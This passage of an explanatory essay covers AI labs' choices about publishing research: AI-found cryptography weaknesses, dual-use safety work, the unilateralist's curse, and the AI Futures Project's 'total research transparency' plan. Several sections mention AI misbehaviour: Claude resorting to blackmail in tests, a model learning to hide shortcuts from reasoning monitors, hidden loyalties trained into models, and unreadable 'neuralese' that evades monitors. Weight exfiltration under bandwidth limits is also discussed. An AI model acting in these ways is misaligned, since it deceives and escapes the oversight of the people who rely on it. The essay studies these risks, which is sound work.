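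The second case concerned lattice-based cryptography, which hides data in grids with many dimensions. Two of the main post-quantum standards, meant to resist attack by future quantum computers, rely on it. Anthropic sent its findings to outside cryptographers on November 16, also shared drafts with the US government, and posted four papers on November 30. The main attack needs a quantum computer and beats known methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers, the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. Publishing the attack was therefore safe, and it let other cryptographers test and extend the work. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography,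 because only that would make it more trustworthy.

However, garbled versions of the secret had started to leak during those two weeks. On November 26, the journal *Nature* discussed rumors that AI had broken internet encryption. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an organizer of an MIT cryptography workshop then renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which people online took as a clue. Elon Musk said he had heard that somebody had broken RSA, a much older system that protects online banking. Anthropic's papers had nothing to do with RSA, but Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim.

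The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the people who had kept the result secret for causing unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, mostly blamed the commentators who would not wait. Glazer's criticism is easier to make in hindsight, since the private review was partly meant to find out whether the result was dangerous. But Anthropic could have said earlier that a review was under way and which family of algorithms it concerned. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends short, dated statements of what is known, what is still confidential and what people should do. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, for which astronomers updated the published odds of an impact with Earth as they gathered data.

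### The announcement of December 2026

The third case was more serious because it involved cryptography that people were already using. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported weaknesses in it to the US government. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some existing cryptography. The agencies did not name the algorithms, but they urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Three days later, the two companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

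OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and had no connection with the lattice papers. The companies had withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems sooner.

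The best outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told reporters that a new and "valid" discovery had been made about algorithms in current use. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that he would not give specifics, and that the agency agreed there was no immediate and widespread threat. His confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies were exaggerating to get attention, but it doesn't let anyone else judge how bad the weaknesses are.

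Cryptographers can't check an attack they haven't seen. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify because Anthropic could share code that breaks a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. For subtler attacks, a machine-checked proof can help, though human experts may still need to confirm that it proves the right thing. Working code would reveal the December method, and a detailed proof probably would too, so the public has to trust the two companies and the governments they briefed.

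The US government may have wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to do more than withhold the method. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it. In their statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and pointed out that there are labs outside the United States.

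### What does an announcement without a method give away?

Outsiders quickly narrowed down where the weaknesses might be. The official announcements had already pointed to the mathematics of algorithms in current use and ruled out the post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. When asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography," according to Gongora in *Digital security*.

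Other experts searched the NSA's wording for clues. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that several pointed to P-256, a popular elliptic curve that the agency had dropped from a list of recommendations in 2015. By December 4, Google and Mozilla had announced that their browsers would move away from it. After March 15, Google's Chrome will show a full-page warning to users who visit a site whose certificate depends on P-256.

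None of this confirms that P-256 is weak. Mozilla said it had no inside information, and Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break it in practice. But an attacker could still choose to examine P-256 first without that confirmation.

The clues are little help to a criminal who has neither advanced mathematical skill nor a very strong model, but they could greatly help a state or rival lab whose model is nearly as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Searching for a weakness in well-studied cryptography used to look like a waste of money, but such an attacker now knows that two labs succeeded.

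Defenders still needed a public warning. A little more than half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, so no one could have warned all their owners privately. But defenders could start replacing the old algorithms without knowing how the attack works, so withholding the method hurt them less than it would in most other cases.

The method may not stay secret long enough for other organizations to migrate. Rivals usually catch up with a released model in about six months, and perhaps in a year or so with an unreleased one. OpenAI and Anthropic could finish their own migration in that time. Britain's NCSC asks organizations to complete their highest-priority work by January 1, 2031, and its timetable for everyone runs to 2035. Whitehouse thought this timetable was sufficient, and said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum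 protection. But the method is unlikely to stay secret for four years if rivals keep catching up within months, so organizations that follow the slower timetable are relying on the attack being impractical.

### Can labs publish safety research and keep their training methods?

A lab can't easily publish only the research that makes AI safer and hold back the research that makes it stronger, because some research does both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Researchers developed this method to make models do what people want, but it also turned text predictors into useful chatbots, which brought the labs customers and money for building stronger models.

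Tests of dangerous abilities can also help developers improve their products, because evaluators have to find ways to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same methods. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which kinds of safety research countries such as the United States and China could safely work on together. They identified four risks:

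1. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
2. It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judged verification and shared protocols to be less risky than the other areas. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Shared protocols include safety frameworks and common standards for reporting incidents. Verification mostly confirms what a developer already knows about its own system, and shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Both still carry some risk. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data center may also see how the building is protected.

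Bucknall and colleagues were more worried about shared infrastructure, because the same computers and software can train stronger models. They also worried about evaluations, because a test of a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a target. They did not rule out sharing in either area, and thought rivals could more easily share some tests, such as those for false or biased answers.

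Their ranking comes from expert reasoning rather than records of past cooperation, and a lab would need to adjust it somewhat before applying it to publication. A reader of a paper has no shared system in which to hide a backdoor, so the fourth risk mostly disappears. The first two risks grow because a published paper reaches every developer, not just one partner.

Some safety knowledge can be shared without the dangerous details. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

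Reports of training mistakes may be the closest equivalent in AI. Suppose a lab means to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would miss the problem, and could easily mistake the change for an improvement. Another lab could learn to avoid this mistake from a single paragraph containing almost nothing that would help it build a stronger model.

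If labs keep such reports to themselves, each may have to make the same mistake. Their safety teams also repeat one another's work, and a lab may release a powerful model without a safeguard that a competitor has already developed. Labs often don't publish because writing a paper takes time and many results are minor, but they have less innocent reasons too. Anthropic attracted hostile headlines when it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, while labs that published no such results avoided them. A lab may also want to sell its models as safer than its competitors'. Makers of self-driving cars have been reluctant to share crash data partly because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

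Labs could share the more sensitive work only with one another, perhaps through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. That would prevent some duplication without helping attackers, although academics and the public still wouldn't see the work. It also wouldn't solve the problem of research that improves both safety and capability, since the other labs are competitors who could use it.

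### When several labs hold the same result

A lab's caution achieves little if another lab has the same result and publishes it. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, and that person is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its benefits. The result can be harmful even if nobody is reckless or malicious.

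Suppose that five labs hold the same result, and that publishing it would do 10 units more harm than good. Each lab makes its own estimate, which differs from the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The chance that any particular lab publishes by mistake is about 16%. The chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%.

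The labs could instead agree on a rule. The table compares some possible rules, both for this result and for a useful one whose publication would do 10 units more good than harm.

| Who decides | Chance of publishing the harmful result | Chance of publishing the useful result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lab holds the result | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five labs can publish | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
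| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote does well at both preventing harmful publications and allowing useful ones. Giving every lab a veto prevents nearly all the harmful publications but also blocks more than half of the useful ones, so the most cautious lab can be as much of a problem as the least cautious.

The example assumes that the labs make independent mistakes. Real labs read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so they often make the same mistakes. An extra lab therefore adds less risk than the formula implies. Commercial incentives could have the opposite effect if one lab profits from publishing and the rest don't. The risk also depends heavily on the number of groups. If 100 groups could each release something like GPT-2, and each had a 2% chance of doing so, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

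Labs also can't vote on a result if they don't know who else has it, and a lab that keeps a discovery secret prevents others from learning that there is anything to coordinate about. In the cryptography case, OpenAI and Anthropic solved this problem by reporting to the US government, which could see that both had found weaknesses and help them agree on what to say. A lab in China that found the same weaknesses would have no reason to report them to the US government, and could publish or use the method without asking anybody.

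## What would happen if nearly all AI research were public at once?

If AI labs could all see one another's research, they would know who else held a dangerous result. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, proposed "total research transparency", under which every frontier lab's code, experiments and training methods would become public almost as soon as they existed, but model weights would stay secret.

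The proposal is part of a larger plan called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the plan as slowing down research, making labs more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Plan A is not advice for a single lab today, because a lab that published all its methods now would help its competitors go faster, with no agreement to hold them back.

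### The agreement that comes first

Plan A is a scenario that begins with a deal between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check the other's compliance. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes a system for doing this. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them into datacenters that both sides can inspect. Each government could expect to find about 98.5% of the other's chips. The rest might end up in a covert project to develop AI in breach of the deal.

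Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but below a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise at the same time. In the scenario, they pause in the mid-2030s, when the best models match top human experts, and use those models to work on AI safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without a deal.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described its four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. For reversibility, the plan would put new datacenters where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed.

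In the simplest models of an AI race, sharing methods is dangerous because it shrinks the lead that gives a developer time for safety work. Under Plan A, that time would come from the agreement instead.

### How the datacenters would work

The plan separates two kinds of datacenter. Inference datacenters run finished, approved models for customers, including models used for chatbots, agents and robot control. They accept any request, but only the model's answers can leave. Companies run experiments and train new models in research and development (R&D) datacenters. They would still own and operate these datacenters, on shared campuses where US and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices check that each company records what it does.

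Inside an R&D datacenter, all information goes into one of two databases. The opaque database holds the model weights, the numbers a model computes while it runs, some of the training settings and most of the training data. No human, including the company's own researchers, can look at it directly. The transparent database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning.

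A third, transparent database is open to the whole world and records everything that enters or leaves. Anybody can request an item from it, but the outgoing connection carries only about 1 megabyte a second, so people bid for space in a continuous auction. Whatever the winner takes out also goes into the public database, where everyone else can read it for free.

Members of the public could buy computing time in these datacenters and do the same research as the labs' own staff. Suppose a university researcher suspects that a new training method makes models less likely to admit mistakes. The researcher buys some time, trains a half-finished version of the model with and without the method, and asks an AI inside the datacenter to compare the results. The researcher never sees the weights. A 10-megabyte report on the experiment would take ten seconds to leave the datacenter at full speed, and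 then the lab's critics and competitors could read it too.

Customers' conversations with AI would not become public. Ordinary users could have full privacy with models somewhat behind the frontier, while companies would have to log riskier uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Models that do AI research would run only inside the R&D datacenters.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn considers these privacy guarantees thin. The plan limits fully private use worldwide to the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but lets other use grow to the equivalent of 100 billion. Governments would have physical access to most of what people and businesses ask their AIs. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A could still work with a much larger private share.

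### What would the speed limit stop?

The limit on outgoing information has to let ideas out and keep weights in. Weights are much bulkier than ideas, but a patient thief could still get them through. For a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte,

time = 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Stealing a 256-gigabyte model would take three days. These figures assume the thief can use the whole connection. Stealing the terabyte would take a little over three years with only 1% of it.

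Scott Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take 20 years only if the model were enormous, at about 630 terabytes, or if the thief could use only about 0.16% of the connection.

The limit therefore delays a thief, and it protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft in time. The auction and the public copies should make theft easier to notice, because a thief would have to outbid other users for days and disguise the weights as something harmless in files that anyone could examine. But a thief could hide data inside ordinary-looking reports, and the AI Futures Project treats the limit as only one layer of defense. The limit also doesn't apply to the fast link that carries finished models from the R&D datacenters to the inference datacenters, and that link might be an easier route for a thief.

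At 1 megabyte a second, labs could publish about 86 gigabytes a day, enough for tens of thousands of research papers with their code. Nearly all new algorithms would become public immediately, while the largest datasets would stay inside the labs.

### Four degrees of secrecy

The AI Futures Project compares total transparency with three other arrangements. Under *filtered transparency*, researchers work inside a guarded area, and auditors write reports that the two governments can redact before publication. The researchers can go home, so information can still leave in their memories. *Algorithmic security* prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and stopping them from sending any information out. The last option is a ban on AI research that needs a lot of computing power, which would leave few new methods to protect.

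| Option | New models? | How well informed is public debate about safety? | Share of algorithms that leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Yes | Very | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Yes | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Yes | Not at all | About 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | No | No new safety claims to debate | No estimate |

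The percentages are guesses that the group calls very rough. It points out that its members are not security experts, and it doesn't say how long the leaks would take. The estimate for total transparency is 67% rather than 100% because some progress consists of better datasets, which are hard to copy and would mostly stay in the opaque database.

If the guesses are about right, publishing everything adds less to the danger than one might expect, because almost half of the algorithms would leak under filtered transparency anyway. Suppose that legal projects make training 32 times as efficient while the deal lasts, and that a covert project gets the leaked share of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale:

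covert project's gain = 32^(share leaked).

The covert project would then become about 10 times as efficient under total transparency, 5 times under filtered transparency, and 1.6 times under algorithmic security, where a sealed datacenter would protect the methods.

The group prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research happened in a sealed datacenter, outsiders would have to trust a few auditors whom they could hardly question. Someone more worried about covert projects could accept most of the group's reasoning and still choose one of the more secretive options.

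### The case for letting everyone look

The main argument for total transparency is that it would let outsiders check safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Under Plan A, officials would have to judge these cases and decide which capabilities and algorithms to forbid. At present, the experts with the latest information work for the companies that officials would be regulating. Showing the evidence to rival labs would help, since companies are happy to point out a competitor's recklessness, but they all share an interest in weak rules. If the evidence were public, academics and independent researchers could write their own analyses, and courts could use those analyses to check whether a regulator was treating a company fairly.

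Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea for a similar reason. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that redaction was only part of METR's difficulty when it assessed four companies. METR also had to decide in advance what to ask, and every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. With total transparency, scientists could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about and discuss them with anyone from the first day.

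Mathematicians' experience in 2026 partly supports this argument. Outsiders found a mismatch that OpenAI had missed in its Navier–Stokes work, but they could not keep up when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The records of every lab's research would be far longer. The AI Futures Project expects people to use AI models to search and summarize them, so public review would depend heavily on how far people can trust those models.

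More people could also do safety research. Only a small fraction of qualified researchers now have access to the latest models and evidence, because the rest work at trailing companies, nonprofits and universities. Under Plan A, the others could experiment on unfinished frontier models and see the results of everyone else's experiments. They would still have to pay for computing time, so a rich company could do far more of this work than a university group.

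Companies would also have less reason to race for secret methods. The AI Futures Project's example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, because monitors use it to catch misbehavior. But each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does it first. If all research were public, a company would see a competitor's attempt immediately and would have to share any advantage from its own. Under filtered transparency, companies would again have a reason to explore it. A company that found a promising form of neuralese might even try to persuade regulators that it was safer than it sounded.

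Cheating on the agreement would also become harder. A company disguising a forbidden training run could try to outwit a small team of overworked auditors, but it could not predict what every competitor, academic and hobbyist might look for in its records.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly serve a particular person, company or government at the expense of its users. Cotra thinks this matters because governments and armies may come to depend on AI systems that make millions of important decisions a day. A company might add a hidden loyalty for its own benefit or on secret orders from a government.

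Total transparency would make it much harder to hide a loyalty in a frontier model. US and Chinese monitors would record each step of training, and anybody could trace a model's behavior back to the code that produced it. The two governments would probably have to work together to hide a loyalty. Auditors alone might miss one or not object to it. For example, if American companies all gave their models the same political slant, a US auditor who shared that slant might say nothing, and a Chinese auditor might be busy with something else.

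The secret databases weaken this argument. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project wrote that training code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which nobody can yet read. After a reader disagreed, a co-author conceded that this was misleading, because most of the training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it. That database is also the obvious place to hide data that makes a model secretly loyal to someone, since a few thousand well-chosen examples could be enough to change how a model behaves.

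One reader would rather have had the weights, because many existing tools for studying a model's inner workings need only those. Another added that code and data reveal less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, since they don't show how the finished model will act in new situations. People could partly get around this by buying computing time and testing the model inside the datacenter, but they would be testing for loyalties that someone had designed to stay hidden.

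The AI Futures Project would still keep weights secret, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

### Could a published method be too dangerous?

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* think its plan controls the wrong thing. One argues in the comments that researchers will probably discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they publish it, controls on giant datacenters will no longer help. The commenter cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train a superintelligence once the right approach is known. The commenter would instead restrict publication, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons and military radar, and let only researchers with a security clearance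 learn about advanced methods.

The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A is meant to get most progress from more computing power, that regulators would ban the most dangerous lines of research, and that restricting what researchers can say would make public debate about safety worse. Another commenter doubts that a small group could build superintelligence this way, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale. A third points out that secrecy would leave the method with the US and Chinese governments, each of which could use it without the other knowing. The first reader accepts that this would probably end in disaster too, and hopes only for a delay.

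These replies don't address timing. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice almost immediately and start to argue about it. The US president and Xi Jinping eventually agree to a ban. By then, anyone running a covert project has also read the results, and according to the scenario, continual learning is a huge gift to such projects. Regulators can ban a published method only after everyone has seen it. Total transparency is safe in such cases only if the early results are too limited to build on, or if regulators can recognize a dangerous line of research before it produces any.

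A new method might also make existing open-weight models dangerous, since people already have copies that nobody can recall. There is some precedent for this, as OpenAI's first reasoning models gained most of their advantage from later training. If a similar improvement were public and cheap, people could apply it to any open model they had downloaded. Plan A would limit the danger by banning new advanced open-weight models and putting most chips under inspection. Kokotajlo has said the plan would still work without the ban, but then the number of models people could improve would keep growing.

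Publication is also permanent. One commenter thinks that people this uncertain about AI policy should choose plans they can change later, and total transparency isn't one. It also fits badly with the plan's fourth principle. If the deal collapses, the two countries can destroy each other's new datacenters and return to roughly the computing power they had before, but they can't take back published algorithms. Another commenter worried that total transparency would turn a world where Anthropic might build superintelligence into one where dozens of labs might. The AI Futures Project's main answer is to discover fewer algorithms. It could add that leaks are permanent too, and that by its own estimate almost half of all methods would leak under filtered transparency.

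### How much would covert projects gain?

A covert project could read everything the legal projects published without having to obey their limits. One commenter asked why it would still need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when countries racing at full speed would have been about a year away at the start of the pause. The AI Futures Project replied that the covert project would have far fewer chips. In the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the covert project would have about 1/200 as much computing power as that research uses.

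The group also thinks other countries would probably detect a project of that size, and that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring technology would make them very confident that no such project existed. Another commenter doubts that anyone would try one, because leaders who feared AI enough to sign the deal would also fear their own secret project.

This reply is weakest on chips. If better algorithms are driving most progress, as Kaplan holds, the same 500,000 chips will be able to do more each year, and total transparency would give their owners most of the improvements. The covert project also needs only enough computing power to get past the ceiling at which the legal projects have agreed to stop, not as much as those projects have.

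### Would companies still look for an edge?

A company that discovers a method would still be the first to use it, because its competitors would need time to understand the method and perhaps three months to train a model with it. Publishing could also improve the company's reputation. Nevin Freeman suggested on a podcast that publishing might motivate researchers more than secrecy does, because companies would offer them the rewards of academic life on top of high salaries. According to an account in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this compelling. He conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend on regulation, because transparency could not be relied on to slow it.

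Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has the opposite worry, that forcing companies to share their discoveries will discourage them from making any. The AI Futures Project agrees that forced sharing would weaken the commercial incentive, but calls this "a feature, not a bug". Krier and Freeman can't both be right about the overall effect, and nobody has tested either prediction on companies that spend billions of dollars on research.

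Companies might also look for advantages they don't have to share. One commenter expects them to favor methods that work only with their own data or special hardware. Keeping most training data secret, as this design does, would encourage that. If data matters more than recipes at the frontier, as it did in Patel and Han's small experiments, total transparency could shift the race from algorithms to data. Companies would still be racing, but the race might be less dangerous because large datasets are harder for a covert project to copy than ideas are.

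The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a lab that can't hide its results may avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests for bad behavior, and concentrate on work that looks good. Labs already have some reason to do this, as Anthropic found when its blackmail tests made headlines. Filtered transparency would reduce the pressure, because only auditors and other companies would see the results. Under total transparency, outsiders could partly make up for the missing research by buying computing time and running the embarrassing tests themselves, but they would often have less money than the lab and less idea of where to look.

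### Who would agree to it?

The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose total transparency, because companies would lose their main advantage over competitors and the government would be giving a rival country information it could use against the United States. Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order" because the United States would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and would itself lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. But she warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the AI systems that may soon have great power over them.

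Not everyone in the labs would be opposed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with the whole plan but loves its push for more transparency and for spreading AI widely. Zvi also reports a disagreement about China. Some critics think it would never sign a deal that kept it behind the United States, while Washington would insist on staying ahead. Total transparency would give Chinese companies American methods, which could make the deal more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

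The inspections the deal depends on would also need technology that is not ready. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new datacenter. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that by the project's own account, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and important work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years between early prototypes and worldwide enforcement.

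Even if both countries signed, they would need a way to settle disputes over what the published research showed. 1a3orn likes the idea of public knowledge about training but objects that the deal includes no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the continual-learning episode, the two leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until one gives way. 1a3orn argues that countries would hesitate to sign if the only remedy for a failed negotiation were to destroy each other's datacenters. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, in which neither side can see what the other is doing.

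Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how slowly this might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new dataset, and academics notice that its model seems smarter than the tests show. The responsible US agency has 200 employees and dozens of other complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that governments could slow progress more than twofold this way, and would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Kokotajlo thought dismantling them might be as good as Plan A or better. Total transparency would make the vague paper matter less, because the company's code would be on record, but the dataset would probably be secret and the agency would be just as busy.

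Plan A puts the chance that anything like it happens at 5% to 20%, and says that it doesn't depend on total transparency and could work with a filtered version. Since publishing it, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese labs learn so much from American ones that slowing the American labs would slow the Chinese ones too. That reasoning works only while the American labs' newest methods are not public. If the United States slowed its labs but also made them publish everything, Chinese labs could use each new method without being bound by the American limits.
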